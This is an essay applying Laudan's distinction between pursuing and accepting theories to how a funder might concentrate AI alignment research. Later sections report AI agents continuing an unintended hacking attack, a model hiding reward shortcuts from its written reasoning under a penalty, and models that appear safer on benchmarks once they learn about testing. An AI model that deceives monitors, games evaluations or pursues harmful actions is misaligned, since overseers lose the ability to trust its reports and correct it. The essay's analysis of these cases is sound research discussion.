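# Pursuit-Worthiness and Acceptance as Grounds for Concentrating Alignment Research

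## What is the difference between accepting an approach and pursuing it?

Philosophers of science distinguish between accepting a theory and pursuing it. To accept a theory is to treat it as correct, or as settled enough to build on. To pursue it is to develop, apply and test it without being committed to its being correct. Philosophers began using the words this way in the 1970s, while trying to explain how scientists could sensibly spend years on theories they did not believe. The distinction matters just as much to the people who fund research.

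Suppose a foundation divides its budget for AI alignment research among ten approaches, and one begins to look much better than the rest. Its researchers report new results every few months and have a plausible account of how the work would carry over to more capable systems, but nobody has shown that it works. The board must decide whether to move most of the money to this approach. One member wants evidence that it is right before the other nine lose their grants. Her colleague answers that there will be no such evidence until somebody funds the work. She wants grounds to accept the approach, while he thinks grounds to pursue it are enough.

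*Alignment* means making AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend, though researchers dispute the exact definition. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find three ideals behind the word: that a system carries out its tasks reliably, that it does not worsen harmful trends in society, and that a very capable future system does not take control away from people. These ideals can conflict. For example, training a model to make fewer false statements makes it a better tool, but someone who fears a takeover may object that the same training makes a hostile system more competent. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) denies that alignment is well defined at all, because it presumes a stable and identifiable set of human intentions or values.

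An *approach* is a line of alignment research with its own methods and assumptions. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training, and work on robustness, evaluation and interpretability (the attempt to understand a model from its internal computations). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) adds scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. An approach is broader than a hypothesis, so it is not simply true or false, but it rests on claims that could be false. Interpretability researchers, for instance, bet that a model's internals contain something people can read, and that what they read will include whatever makes the model dangerous.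 To accept an approach is to treat such claims as established.

Alignment researchers often call their field *preparadigmatic*, a term that comes from the work of the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* summarises him, consists of the generalisations, metaphysical commitments, values and model solutions that a scientific community shares and that guide its research. Members of a preparadigmatic field share no such framework and do not agree on which problems matter, which methods are sound or what would count as success. Alignment shows some signs of this. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) was still calling for a shared terminology, and for conferences and journals common to the field's sub-communities. A field can be preparadigmatic to a greater or lesser degree, and a single approach can have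 settled problems and methods of its own even when the field around it has none. The foundation therefore has no agreed standard for comparing approaches.

### Where the distinction comes from

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers had little to say about the decision to work on an unproven idea. One cause was the distinction that Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, drew between the *context of discovery* and the *context of justification*. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, traces it to a 1934 conference in Prague and a short note that Reichenbach published the next year. Reichenbach conceded there that finding a new theory is no more open to rules than guessing riddles, but he thought that scientists defending a theory in public follow principles of induction that a philosopher can write down. By 1938 he had turned this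 into a division of labour in which psychologists and historians describe how scientists actually think, and philosophers reconstruct the arguments that would justify the result. The American philosopher Larry Laudan has stressed that Reichenbach's two contexts were two kinds of account of the same episode, not successive stages of research.

A decision to spend ten years on an unproven theory fits badly under either discovery or justification, because the person making it already has the theory but does not yet have the evidence. Reichenbach treated such a case as a matter of justification. He argued that Einstein's theory of gravitation was a great discovery even before astronomers confirmed it, because the known facts already pointed to it. Nyrup observes that Reichenbach seems never to have considered that a scientist might have a good reason to take up a theory other than evidence of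 its truth.

Other philosophers had relied on reasons for pursuit without giving them a separate name. In 1903, Charles Sanders Peirce described abduction as a form of reasoning that "commits us to nothing" and only puts a hypothesis on "our docket of cases to be tried". Karl Popper held in 1934 that evidence can refute theories but never support them, and concluded that scientists should often prefer the less probable theory. For example, the claim that all planets move in circles cannot be more probable than the claim that they all move in ellipses, because a circle is a special ellipse. But any observation that refutes the ellipse claim also refutes the circle claim, and many observations would refute only the circle claim. Preferring the circle claim would be perverse as advice about what to believe but makes good sense as advice about what to test first, and Nyrup proposes reading much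 of Popper's early method that way.

Laudan published the distinction between a *context of pursuit* and a context of acceptance in 1977. According to Nyrup, Laudan and Philip Quinn had each arrived at the idea by 1973. Laudan wanted to answer an argument, which he associated with Kuhn and others, that science must be irrational because scientists so often adopt theories with less evidence than their rivals, or adopt several incompatible theories at once. Adopting theories in this way does look irrational if it means accepting them, but there may be nothing wrong with it if it only means working on them.

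*Scientific Promise* (Fischer 2026) quotes Laudan's version of the distinction. When scientists accept a theory, they choose to treat it "as if it were true". When they pursue one, they choose what to work on, and they often choose theories that are "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". By Laudan's criteria, scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is solving problems fastest. *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt 1990) includes more in acceptance: "the belief that the theory provides the best of all available explanations" and, for those who think science describes an unobservable reality, the belief that the things the theory posits exist. For Whitt, to pursue a theory can mean to improve it or just "to make use of it in some portion of one's research activities". *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer 2025)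 provisionally adopts Peter Achinstein's definition of pursuit, which lists activities: stating a hypothesis "as precisely as possible", connecting it with others, trying it out in new fields, working out what follows from it and testing it. Achinstein expressly excludes "taking some epistemic stand with respect to it", such as believing it or thinking it probable.

These philosophers agree more about pursuit than about acceptance. For Laudan, accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, which is much weaker than the belief Whitt requires. Nyrup mentions another sense of acceptance, relying on a model for a particular practical purpose, which may be the most important one for alignment. A company that releases a system after relying on some method to certify it as safe has accepted that method, whatever its engineers privately think, and a mistake at that stage can do far more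 harm than a wasted grant.

Whitt describes how many chemists, through most of the nineteenth century, used John Dalton's atomic theory in their research while declining to accept it. Edward Frankland said that he did not want to be a "blind believer" in atoms and could not accept the theory as true, but that he had used it and would continue to use it "as a useful ladder". Pursuit had its own standards, which a theory could fail. In the 1880s Jacobus van 't Hoff judged the kinetic-molecular theory by its results, which he likened to a return barely matching the 4 per cent interest then current, and thought it unworthy of further work.

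### The problem of innovation

Philosophers call the puzzle behind this distinction the *problem of innovation*. No new theory could ever catch up with an old one if scientists followed the sensible-sounding rule of working only on well-supported theories. A new theory has little support because it has had little testing, and it can gain support only if people work on it, which the rule forbids. Yet every old theory was once new. Laudan and Laudan (1989) ask in *Dominance and the Disunity of Method* "how can it ever be rational for scientists to utilize new theories" if the standards for acceptance are demanding. Fischer notes Paul Feyerabend's complaint that anyone who wants a guarantee before the research starts has the order backwards, since only the research could supply it.

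Laudan's distinction removes the puzzle by dropping the rule, since it makes support the test for accepting a theory and leaves the decision to work on it to some other test. Rachel and Larry Laudan later offered a different solution, that scientists in the same field hold different standards, so a theory most of them find weak may already look good to a few. This may well describe some early converts to new theories, but not Frankland, who found the atomic theory unacceptable by his own standards and worked with it anyway.

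Fischer shows that pursuit requires a different standard from acceptance, not just weaker evidence. If both judgements used the same standard, the established theory would beat the newcomer on the pursuit test as well, and by the same margin, so a scientist choosing between them would still have no reason to pick the newcomer. The standard for pursuit must let a badly supported theory rank above a well-supported one. Analogy is a candidate, since it is weak as proof but often useful as a guide to what to try next. Duerr and Fischer also point to models that everybody knows to be false, such as the Ising model, which grossly and deliberately simplifies magnetism. Physicists widely think it worth exploring, though nobody expects to accept it as a true description.

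### How the two judgements come apart

In 1976 Ernan McMullin argued, in a passage that Fischer quotes, that one can't infer how well established a theory is from its potential for future research, or its potential from how well established it is. Having many untested suggestions may give a theory great potential and also leave it poorly established.

The usual example of a theory worth pursuing before it was acceptable is the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers. According to *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons*, by Fleisher, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren started work, the consensus blamed excess stomach acid, often due to stress, and researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial explanation in the 1950s. *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer* reports that pathologists had been seeing small curved bacteria in the stomach lining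 since 1870 but had dismissed them as irrelevant contaminants. A doctor around 1980 who went by the published research had good reason to favour acid, but could also see that hardly anyone was looking for the bacteria or trying to eradicate them, and that treatment would change if they did cause ulcers. Marshall and Warren's 1984 proposal that a bacterium caused chronic inflammation of the stomach met great scepticism. Within a few years the field accepted that link and the link to ulcers, and the two later received a Nobel Prize.

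Hindsight makes this case look easier than it was, because readers who know the outcome will naturally feel that the bacterial theory deserved a hearing all along. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* sets out and re-examines the standard account, in which ulcer research followed the worse of two hypotheses for three decades. Fischer distinguishes a project's worth as people can judge it beforehand from its worth once the results are in. Testing the bacterial theory could still have been a good decision even if the bacteria had turned out to be harmless and acid had remained the accepted cause.

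Fischer takes an example of the opposite case from Thomas Nickles. David Hilbert solved a long-standing problem about invariants, the algebraic expressions that stay the same when their variables undergo certain transformations, and his solution ended a research programme. James Watson and Francis Crick also solved a long-standing problem when they worked out the structure of DNA, but the structure suggested how genetic material might copy itself, and a whole field grew from that. Scientists accepted both results, but only the DNA result led to much further research. A foundation that funded whatever was best established would have had no basis for choosing between them.

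### A quarrel about promise

Kuhn used sixteenth-century astronomy to show how reasonable scientists can disagree over what he called theory choice. Ptolemaic astronomers put the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus put the Sun there. Copernicus's system was simpler in one respect, because it explained why planets sometimes seem to reverse course without the extra circles that the Ptolemaic system used for this. The Ptolemaic system was more consistent with the physics of the day, most of it Aristotle's, which required a stationary Earth. Astronomers valued both simplicity and consistency but weighed them differently, so they chose different theories.

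Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, thinks that Kuhn misidentified what the disagreement was about. When Copernicus began, there was no worked-out Sun-centred system to compare with the Ptolemaic system, which he still considered the most successful available. He began because he doubted that further revision would ever make the Ptolemaic system both simpler and more accurate, and he thought he might do better by rebuilding it from the foundations.

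After Copernicus published his system in 1543, astronomers agreed to a fair extent about its strengths and weaknesses. Many were glad that he did without the equant, an off-centre point about which a planet was supposed to move at a steady rate. Tycho Brahe and a group of astronomers at Wittenberg liked his way of avoiding it so much that they tried to use it in Earth-centred systems. Most astronomers also saw the system's conflict with Aristotle's physics as a real problem. Some took it as a reason to believe the Earth stood still, while others, including Galileo, set about developing a physics in which the Earth could move.

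One might object that this is still indirectly a disagreement about truth, since someone who is confident that Mars goes round the Earth will expect more from Ptolemaic research. Lichtenstein grants that such beliefs affect judgements of promise but replies that other considerations do too. This reply is only partly convincing for Brahe and the Wittenberg astronomers, because a belief that the Earth stands still may well have decided what they worked on. It is much stronger for Copernicus, who had no rival system to accept when he began. Similarly, alignment researchers who argue over whether interpretability "works" may agree on nearly every published result but disagree about where five more years of effort would lead.

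### Two rules for concentration

Judging an approach promising does not by itself commit anyone to dropping the alternatives. Laudan allowed that a scientist can be "working alternately in two different, and even mutually inconsistent, research traditions", though it would be awkward to believe both. What is worth pursuing for a community also does not settle what each member should do. Fischer, a philosopher, can think climate research highly worth pursuing without having any reason to take it up himself. The foundation's decision is harder because it concerns *concentration*, putting most of a field's people, money and computing power into one approach, which leaves less for the other nine.

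The board could follow one of two rules. The first, an acceptance rule, is that a field should concentrate on one approach only when it has good grounds to treat that approach as correct, or as established well enough to take as given. The argument for this rule is that concentration has some of the practical effects of acceptance, whether or not people believe the approach is correct. Rival groups break up, students train in the favoured methods, and if the approach is wrong, few people may be left who can discover that.

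A pursuit rule allows a field to concentrate on an approach that nobody is yet justified in accepting, provided that the approach merits further work more than its rivals do. The argument for this rule is the problem of innovation applied to a whole field. Some approaches may need most of the available researchers and computing power before they can produce decisive evidence for or against them, so a preparadigmatic field that waits for grounds to accept one could wait a very long time.

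## How does Laudan decide which approach to accept and which to pursue?

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan offered a way to tell which approach merits further work more than its rivals, which a board needs if it wants to follow the pursuit rule. He scored theories by how well they solve problems. Whether to accept a theory depends on how high its score is, and whether to pursue it depends on how fast that score is rising.

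Laudan had a practical reason for counting solved problems instead of asking which theory is true. In *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981), a reply to his early critics, he argued that it is irrational to adopt a goal if we do not know how to reach it, would not recognise it if we did, and cannot tell whether we are getting closer. He thought true theories were a goal of this kind. But scientists can often tell whether a theory solves a problem, even when the theory is false. For example, they readily grant that Ptolemy's astronomy explained why planets sometimes seem to reverse course, although the theory is false.

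### How to score a theory

An *empirical problem* is a question about the world that scientists think needs an answer, such as why heavy bodies fall to the ground. A theory solves the problem if, together with the starting conditions, it logically implies at least an approximate description of what needs explaining. Moser (1991) explains in *Scientific Rationality and Progress* that a theory need not be true or even well confirmed to solve a problem.

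An *anomaly*, in Laudan's sense, is an empirical problem that a theory has not solved but a rival has. It need not conflict with the theory, as an anomaly in the usual sense does. If no theory has solved a problem, it doesn't count against any of them. A theory's score can therefore drop only because someone working on a rival has solved a new problem.

A theory can also have *conceptual problems*, which concern the theory itself rather than the world. It may contradict itself, be too vague, or clash with another theory that scientists have good reason to hold, as Copernicus's astronomy clashed with Aristotle's physics. Laudan included milder conflicts, such as when two theories are logically consistent but implausible together. He also included clashes with philosophical and even religious doctrines, if those doctrines were well founded in experience.

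According to Moser, Laudan gave more weight to a problem if it had been an anomaly for some other theory, if it concerned the basic processes to which scientists hope to reduce others, or if it was more general than another problem, so that any solution to it would also solve the narrower one. An anomaly weighs more if the gap between the prediction and the measurement is large, or if the theory has long failed to deal with it.

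*Problem-solving effectiveness* puts all this together:

effectiveness = weight of solved empirical problems − weight of anomalies − weight of conceptual problems

Laudan wanted scientists to compare *research traditions*, families of theories that share assumptions about what the world contains and how to study it, rather than single theories, which come and go quickly. Moser quotes his description of a tradition as "a set of ontological and methodological do's and don'ts". Scientists can't test a tradition directly, so they have to judge it by the theories its members produce. An alignment approach is more like a tradition than a single theory, since people can, for example, give up one interpretability technique and still be doing interpretability.

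A tradition's *momentary adequacy* is the effectiveness of its latest theories. Its *general progress* is the difference in adequacy between its oldest and newest theories, and its *rate of progress* is the change in its adequacy over some chosen period. The last two can easily differ, since an old tradition may have improved greatly overall but since stalled, while a young one may have achieved little overall but be improving quickly.

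### The two rules, and Dalton's atoms

Laudan's rule for acceptance is to choose the tradition with the highest effectiveness. His rule for pursuit is that "it is always rational to pursue" a tradition that is progressing faster than its rivals. This second rule does not imply that working on a slower tradition is irrational, still less that everybody should work on the fastest.

Laudan's example is John Dalton's atomic theory at the start of the nineteenth century. According to Fischer, the dominant tradition in chemistry was then the theory of elective affinities, which held that elements combine more readily with some elements than with others. It had built up support for a century and could explain many reactions. Dalton's theory was new and had serious problems, but it implied that elements combine in fixed proportions by weight, and in simple multiples of those proportions. For example,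 carbon dioxide contains twice as much oxygen per gram of carbon as carbon monoxide does, which makes sense if it has two oxygen atoms where carbon monoxide has one.

This gave chemists a great deal to do. They could weigh the elements in a compound and work out the relative weights of the atoms, as long as they assumed how many atoms of each kind the compound contained. Dalton assumed that compounds are as simple as possible, so he took water to have one atom of hydrogen and one of oxygen. Since water contains about eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen, an oxygen atom would then weigh about eight times as much as a hydrogen atom. The right figure is about sixteen, because water has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom, but the assumption let chemists get started, and later measurements could correct it.

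By Laudan's rules, a chemist of the time should have accepted the theory of affinities and could rationally have worked on atoms. Besides Frankland, Whitt names William Hyde Wollaston and Jöns Jacob Berzelius as chemists who did roughly that. The case fits the rules well, although the comparison of rates is rough because it contrasts a lively new programme with a mature old one instead of counting problems solved per year.

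Laudan reached the same pair of verdicts about Copernicus. The historian Robert Westman objected that, on this account, the followers of Tycho Brahe and the Jesuits who opposed Copernicus did better than the early Copernicans. Laudan agreed that they probably did, but denied that this was a flaw. He wrote that in the sixteenth century it was more rational to accept Ptolemy's or Tycho's system than Copernicus's, just as it was irrational in the 1930s to accept Alfred Wegener's theory that continents drift. That both theories, or something like them, were later accepted does not show that anyone should have accepted them at the start. People could still explore them, and Laudan cheerfully admitted that he had designed the distinction between acceptance and pursuit to allow both verdicts.

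Imre Lakatos, a philosopher whose work Laudan was partly answering, proposed a different test. A Lakatosian *research programme* has a hard core of assumptions that its members will not give up and a protective belt of others that they adjust when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, at least some of which come true, and degenerating if they merely explain away the failure. Lakatos thought scientists should abandon a programme once it had degenerated enough and a progressive rival was available. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* points out that he did not say how to measure degeneration or how much of it is too much. He also wanted critics to be lenient with young programmes, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* notes, which makes it even harder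 to say when to abandon one. Laudan gave no extra credit for new predictions and allowed scientists to revise even a tradition's most basic assumptions. So a Lakatosian on the foundation's board would ask whether an approach's researchers had predicted any of their results beforehand, while a follower of Laudan would just count the problems they had solved.

### A worked example

Suppose that two of the foundation's ten approaches, A and B, look strongest. A's researchers have solved 40 problems, including 2 last year. B's researchers have solved 8, including 6 last year. If we give every problem the same weight and ignore anomalies and conceptual problems for now, the rule for acceptance favours A because it has the higher total, and the rule for pursuit favours B because it is improving faster.

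The verdicts stay the same when anomalies are counted. If the two approaches have solved entirely different problems, every problem solved by one is an anomaly for the other. A's effectiveness is then 40 − 8 = 32, and B's is 8 − 40 = −32. A year earlier, when A had solved 38 problems and B had solved 2, the figures were 36 and −36. So A's effectiveness fell by 4 last year even though its researchers solved two new problems, and B's rose by 4.

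Now suppose a sceptical board member reads B's six results. Each shows that the same method stops a model from giving one more kind of false answer, and the six kinds are very similar. She thinks the six results solve only one problem. By her count, B solved one problem last year and A solved two, so the pursuit rule favours A.

Her colleague accepts the original count of six but asks how many people did the work. B has 60 researchers and A has 10. B solved one problem for every ten researchers and A solved two, so A was twice as productive per person.

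| How the board measures last year's progress | A | B | Pursuit favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 2 | 6 | B |
| Problems solved, with B's six counted as one | 2 | 1 | A |
| Problems solved per ten researchers | 2 | 1 | A |

The verdict on pursuit has reversed twice, although nobody has learned anything new about whether either method works. The verdict on acceptance is much steadier, because A leads by 40 problems to 3 even by the sceptic's count. Judgements about pursuit are more fragile because they depend on a few recent results, and counting some of them differently can reverse the ranking. This is unfortunate for the board, which wants to move most of its money based on the judgement about pursuit.

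### Can anyone count problems neutrally?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether the "problem of the planets" is one problem or eight. There seems to be no neutral answer. An astronomer whose theory explains every orbit by the same law will naturally see one problem, while an astronomer who needs a separate construction for each planet may see eight. If the count depends on the astronomer's research tradition, the choice of which tradition to pursue depends on it too.

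Early critics suspected that the difficulty was even worse. In *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (1981), the philosopher Noretta Koertge asked whether every theory solves infinitely many problems. Newton's theory, for instance, implies a position for Mars at every moment. Laudan replied that a theory gets credit only for things that somebody has already observed. Nobody can observe infinitely many things, so each theory has solved a finite number of problems, and we can compare those numbers.

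This answers Koertge's question about infinity but not the question about the planets, since one and eight are both finite. In the same reply, Laudan wrote that his theory still needed "unambiguous criteria for individuating problems" and for weighing them, and he called it a sketch rather than a fully developed model. He thought Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities to hypotheses and update them on evidence, might help with this but generally seemed to raise more questions than they settled.

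Weighting the problems causes the same trouble. If each of A's two new problems counts as much as four of B's, A leads by 8 to 6 and the pursuit rule favours A again. Laudan's guidelines help to rank problems but do not give them numerical weights. They imply, for example, that a general problem outweighs a narrow one that it includes, but not by how much. Some of the guidelines also depend on judgements that the rivals already dispute, such as which processes are basic, and alignment researchers are divided in much the same way.

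Koertge also objected that Laudan's definition of a problem is too loose, because it requires only that somebody believes a thing happens and feels that it needs explaining. She imagined a neighbour, Melvin Mushrush, who thinks that little green men are riding on his corn-picker and wonders why. By Laudan's definition he has an empirical problem, though a scientist would surely want to know why he sees little green men. She then imagined two inmates of a madhouse who have both read Laudan. One believes he is Napoleon and wants to know why he is. The other deduces it from the premise that the first man and Napoleon are each the greatest person who ever lived. The answer follows logically and satisfies the standards of their community, so on Laudan's account the inmates seem to have made progress.

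Laudan thought this misrepresented him. He agreed that scientific methods change over time, but denied that people can rationally adopt any method they like. At any given time, some methods are better supported by argument than others, and scientists should use the best available. This seems to answer the madhouse objection well enough, but it is less helpful in a preparadigmatic field, where researchers disagree about which methods are best. If A's researchers and B's researchers each think their own way of testing a solution is the best available, the board cannot use Laudan's reply to decide whose tests to use.

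Moser found this account circular. Laudan defined a rational choice as one that increases problem-solving effectiveness. Measuring effectiveness requires knowing which problems a theory has adequately solved, and Laudan said that scientists decide this by the standards of rational adequacy that prevail at the time. So rationality depends on effectiveness, which in turn depends on standards of rationality. Laudan could avoid the circle because he also said that solving a problem is just a matter of logical implication, which requires no prior judgement of what is rational. But this makes problems too easy to solve. Someone could add a narrow assumption to a theory for each awkward observation, and each addition would raise the theory's measured effectiveness as long as it did not create new problems elsewhere. Moser complained that Laudan treated such patches as perfectly rational and said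 nothing in favour of simplicity. A funder has a further reason to worry, because researchers who know that a board is counting their solved problems can choose easy ones.

These disputes also arise in real fields. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised the pursuit rule with special attention to a controversy over whether it was rational to pursue cognitive science, the study of the mind as something that processes information. Such a controversy would be hard to settle by counting solved problems. A cognitive scientist may think that she has explained how people recognise words by describing the mental representations they use. A psychologist who thinks that talk of mental representations explains nothing will not count this as a solved problem. Their existing disagreement about the field will therefore lead them to disagree about its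 rate of progress.

Counting solved problems is still useful. A board can compare two approaches fairly well when they address the same problems and their proponents accept the same tests, and sometimes one approach will lead on every reasonable count. But when the ranking depends on how the problems are counted, the board has to justify its way of counting on grounds other than the number of solved problems.

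### Can a past rate show where to work next?

If everyone agreed on the count, the board would know how much each approach had achieved last year, but it has to decide what to fund next year. In Fischer's terms, a rate of progress is a *post-hoc* measure, taken after the work, while a decision to pursue an approach needs an *ex-ante* judgement, made before it. A track record can inform that judgement, but the objection is that Laudan treated it as sufficient.

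A new tradition has no track record. Fischer points out that a tradition can have a high rate of progress only if some scientists are already working on it, and asks what rational basis the first of them had for starting. Copernicus and Dalton, for example, had no rate of progress to consult when they began. Laudan's rule was meant to solve the problem of innovation, which is largely about people in this position, but it cannot explain their decision to start.

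A defender of Laudan could reply that the rule is for scientists who join an approach after others have started it. A few scientists take up a new idea because they are curious, stubborn, or dissatisfied with the old one. If they begin to solve problems quickly, others have a good reason to join them. I think this is a reasonable account of how many traditions grow. It fits the foundation's situation better than Copernicus's, because the approach the board is considering already has results. But the board may also receive proposals for approaches that nobody has tried, and the rule gives it no way to choose between them. Later philosophers have tried to fill this gap with signs of promise that do not depend on past success.

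Even where there is a record, the future may not resemble it. Fischer's best defence of Laudan's rule is that a fast-moving tradition tends to raise new questions as well as answer old ones, so people who join it can hope to find some easy problems, whereas in a tradition that has not advanced for years these have probably been solved. This is plausible, but fast progress can also count against joining. If B's researchers solved six problems last year because they began with the easiest ones, next year's will be harder.

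Fischer's example is particle physics. Since finding the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists have searched for other new particles for more than a decade without a conclusive finding. Physicists who want a new collider costing billions have to explain this low rate of progress. But it does not show that the collider would be a waste, because the collider would reach energies that existing ones cannot, and nobody knows what physicists would find there.

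Laudan might answer that a recent rate is fallible evidence but often the best available. That seems right, but it turns his rule into a rule of thumb that people should set aside when they know something more specific, such as why an approach sped up or slowed down. If B's researchers solved six problems because somebody built a tool that works on many more, the board has some reason to expect the rate to continue. But if they solved them by applying an old tool to the last few cases it can handle, the board should expect the rate to fall.

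An approach's rate of progress also depends on how far back one looks. Particle physics has made relatively little progress since 2012, but it is one of the most successful programmes in science if the twentieth century is included. Fischer observes that Laudan never said how to choose the interval. In the invented example, suppose that A is ten years old and B is four. Last year B solved three times as many problems as A, but since they began, A has averaged four problems a year and B two.

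A short interval makes the result depend on luck, such as whether two papers happened to be finished in December or January. A long interval gives an approach credit for successes that may be unrelated to what its researchers can do now. The board could at least set the interval before it looks at the results, so that nobody can choose one that favours their own approach. This would make the procedure fairer, but it would not show that the interval was right.

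### Rates depend on who is working

The number of problems that a tradition solves also depends on how many people are working on it, so its rate of progress can be a very misleading guide to whether it is worth pursuing. Duerr and Fischer illustrate this with the history of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravitation. Physicists worked on the theory intensively from 1915 until the late 1920s, with impressive results. Between about 1925 and 1955 it stagnated and drifted out of the mainstream of physics, and then in the middle and late 1950s both the number of researchers and their output rose sharply. The low rate of progress in 1940 may only have meant that most physicists had moved to more fashionable topics, but a physicist who looked at that rate alone would have had to conclude that general relativity was not worth pursuing.

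As Duerr and Fischer acknowledge, the example refutes only the view that a high rate of progress is *necessary* for a theory to be worth pursuing. Laudan's wording makes it sufficient, so he could say that it was rational to work on faster-moving parts of physics in 1940 without saying that it was irrational to work on relativity. His rule therefore survives the example, but a sufficient condition is much less useful to a funder. The foundation's board has to decide what to cut as well as what to support, and knowing that one approach is rational to pursue gives it no reason to cut the other nine.

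Dividing by the number of researchers, as the board member did when he found that A was twice as productive per person, is an improvement, but it gives an average over everyone already working on an approach. The board needs to know what the next researcher or the next million dollars would add, which can be very different. A's ten researchers may be solving the only problems their method can reach, so an eleventh would have nothing to do. B's sixty may have spent most of the year building equipment that the next sixty can use for free. Duerr and Fischer prefer to weigh what a project could be expected to teach against what it would cost. That comparison is at least about the future, though somebody still has to estimate both.

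Concentration makes the crowding problem worse, because a board that allocates researchers by the raw rate also changes that rate. Suppose the board moves A's ten researchers to B because B solved more problems last year. With seventy researchers, B will probably solve even more next year, and A will solve none. Comparing the two rates will then make the board's choice look right, but it would also have looked right if the board had moved B's sixty researchers to A.

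## What counts as a solved problem when researchers disagree about alignment?

Laudan's rule that a theory gets credit only for explaining what somebody has already observed fits alignment badly. Many alignment researchers worry most about AI systems capable enough to take control away from people. Such systems may not exist yet, and nobody has seen one take control, so by Laudan's rule no approach can have solved the problem of preventing it. A board that followed the rule strictly would give no credit for work on the danger that many researchers joined the field to prevent.

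In practice, researchers measure their progress on *proxies*, which are tasks or tests that stand in for the problem they care about. For example, someone who fears that a future system will pursue its own goals may study what today's language models seem to prefer. Jha and colleagues suggest calling this "preference alignment", to separate the question of whether a model has desirable preferences from the question of whether that brings anyone closer to preventing a takeover. An experiment on today's model can answer the first question but not, by itself, the second. So even if the board could agree on how to count solved problems, it would still have to ask whether solving them helps with the problems it cares about.

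### Solving problems before they appear

In the early 2020s, some alignment researchers argued that their field could not simply borrow the methods of science and engineering. Scientists test a model's predictions against the world, and engineers build something, watch it fail and fix it. Both need access to the thing they are studying, but alignment researchers had no system of the kind they feared. And if such a system were dangerous enough, they might not get a chance to fix it after it failed.

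These researchers still saw some use in experiments, but they thought that every experiment on an existing model needed a further argument to connect it to future ones, and that the field should also use other ways of producing knowledge, such as mathematical proof. For instance, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and surviving. Alex Turner and colleagues later proved a version of this for simplified mathematical environments. They showed that, given certain symmetries in the environment, most variants of any goal make it optimal to pursue such intermediate goals. But the proof does not show which goals people will give to AI systems. The result explains no observation, so it has no obvious place in Laudan's formula, although it might count as removing a conceptual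 problem because it makes a vague argument exact.

In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth made the harsher charge that researchers had drifted away from the problems that mattered most and towards problems on which they could make progress. This could happen without anyone intending it. A researcher who spends three years on a hard problem and fails has little to show a funder, while a colleague who picked an easier one has several papers and can hire students. Laudan's rule for pursuit would make the drift worse, because an approach that moves to easier problems will solve them faster.

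People who work on current systems can reply that this is how science makes progress. Dalton's formula for water was wrong, but it gave chemists something to measure, and their measurements eventually exposed the mistake. Researchers who wait until they can work on the right problem may never find out which of their assumptions are false. The strength of this reply depends on how much we can learn about later models from today's. At one extreme, a method that works on today's models will also work on much more capable ones, and alignment is an ordinary experimental science. At the other, success on today's models is no evidence that a method will work on later ones. Most researchers' views fall somewhere in between, so they can interpret the same experiment very differently.

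The reply has become stronger since Wentworth wrote, because some behaviour that researchers once only imagined has now occurred. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. AI agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack, but continued with it. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Laudan's rule allows credit for preventing this kind of failure now that someone has observed it. But a method that stops these agents may still fail with a more capable system that is better at hiding its actions.

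### When a proxy misleads

A training accident at Google shows how a proxy can improve while the thing it stands for does not. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to learn how they reached the answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that had a penalty for taking shortcuts, which Google accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

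A model can avoid a penalty on openly discussed shortcuts either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. If the foundation's board had been counting openly discussed shortcuts, it would have recorded the same large improvement in both cases, and perhaps a solved problem. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

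Under Goodhart's law, a measure that people optimise hard enough tends to stop tracking what they wanted it to measure. Among other evidence, Großmann cites a 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues optimised models against an imperfect stand-in for what people wanted. As they optimised harder, performance by a better standard first improved and then got worse. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a rate of progress, because a board that looked only at the early results would have seen rapid improvement and might have paid for more of the same training.

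Someone could detect the problem at Google only by finding shortcuts that the model had not mentioned. The board could therefore ask the researchers behind each approach whether they can check their main proxy in a second way that they did not use in training. Even this may not be enough. Großmann also cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about testing can make a model look safer than it is. Such a model might behave just as well on the second check if it recognised that check as a test too.

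None of this shows how often proxies mislead. The Google case is a single accident, and written reasoning may remain fairly reliable when training puts no pressure on it. Interpretability researchers also use proxy tasks, which can fail in other ways. Still, the board cannot assume that a better score means a safer model without an argument for that particular score.

### One result, three verdicts

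A perfectly accurate measurement would not settle the matter either, because researchers want different things from alignment. Jha and colleagues call their three ideals *task reliability*, *social judiciousness* (not worsening harmful trends in society) and *takeover avoidance*. A system can fail at social judiciousness even when it does exactly what its developers intended.

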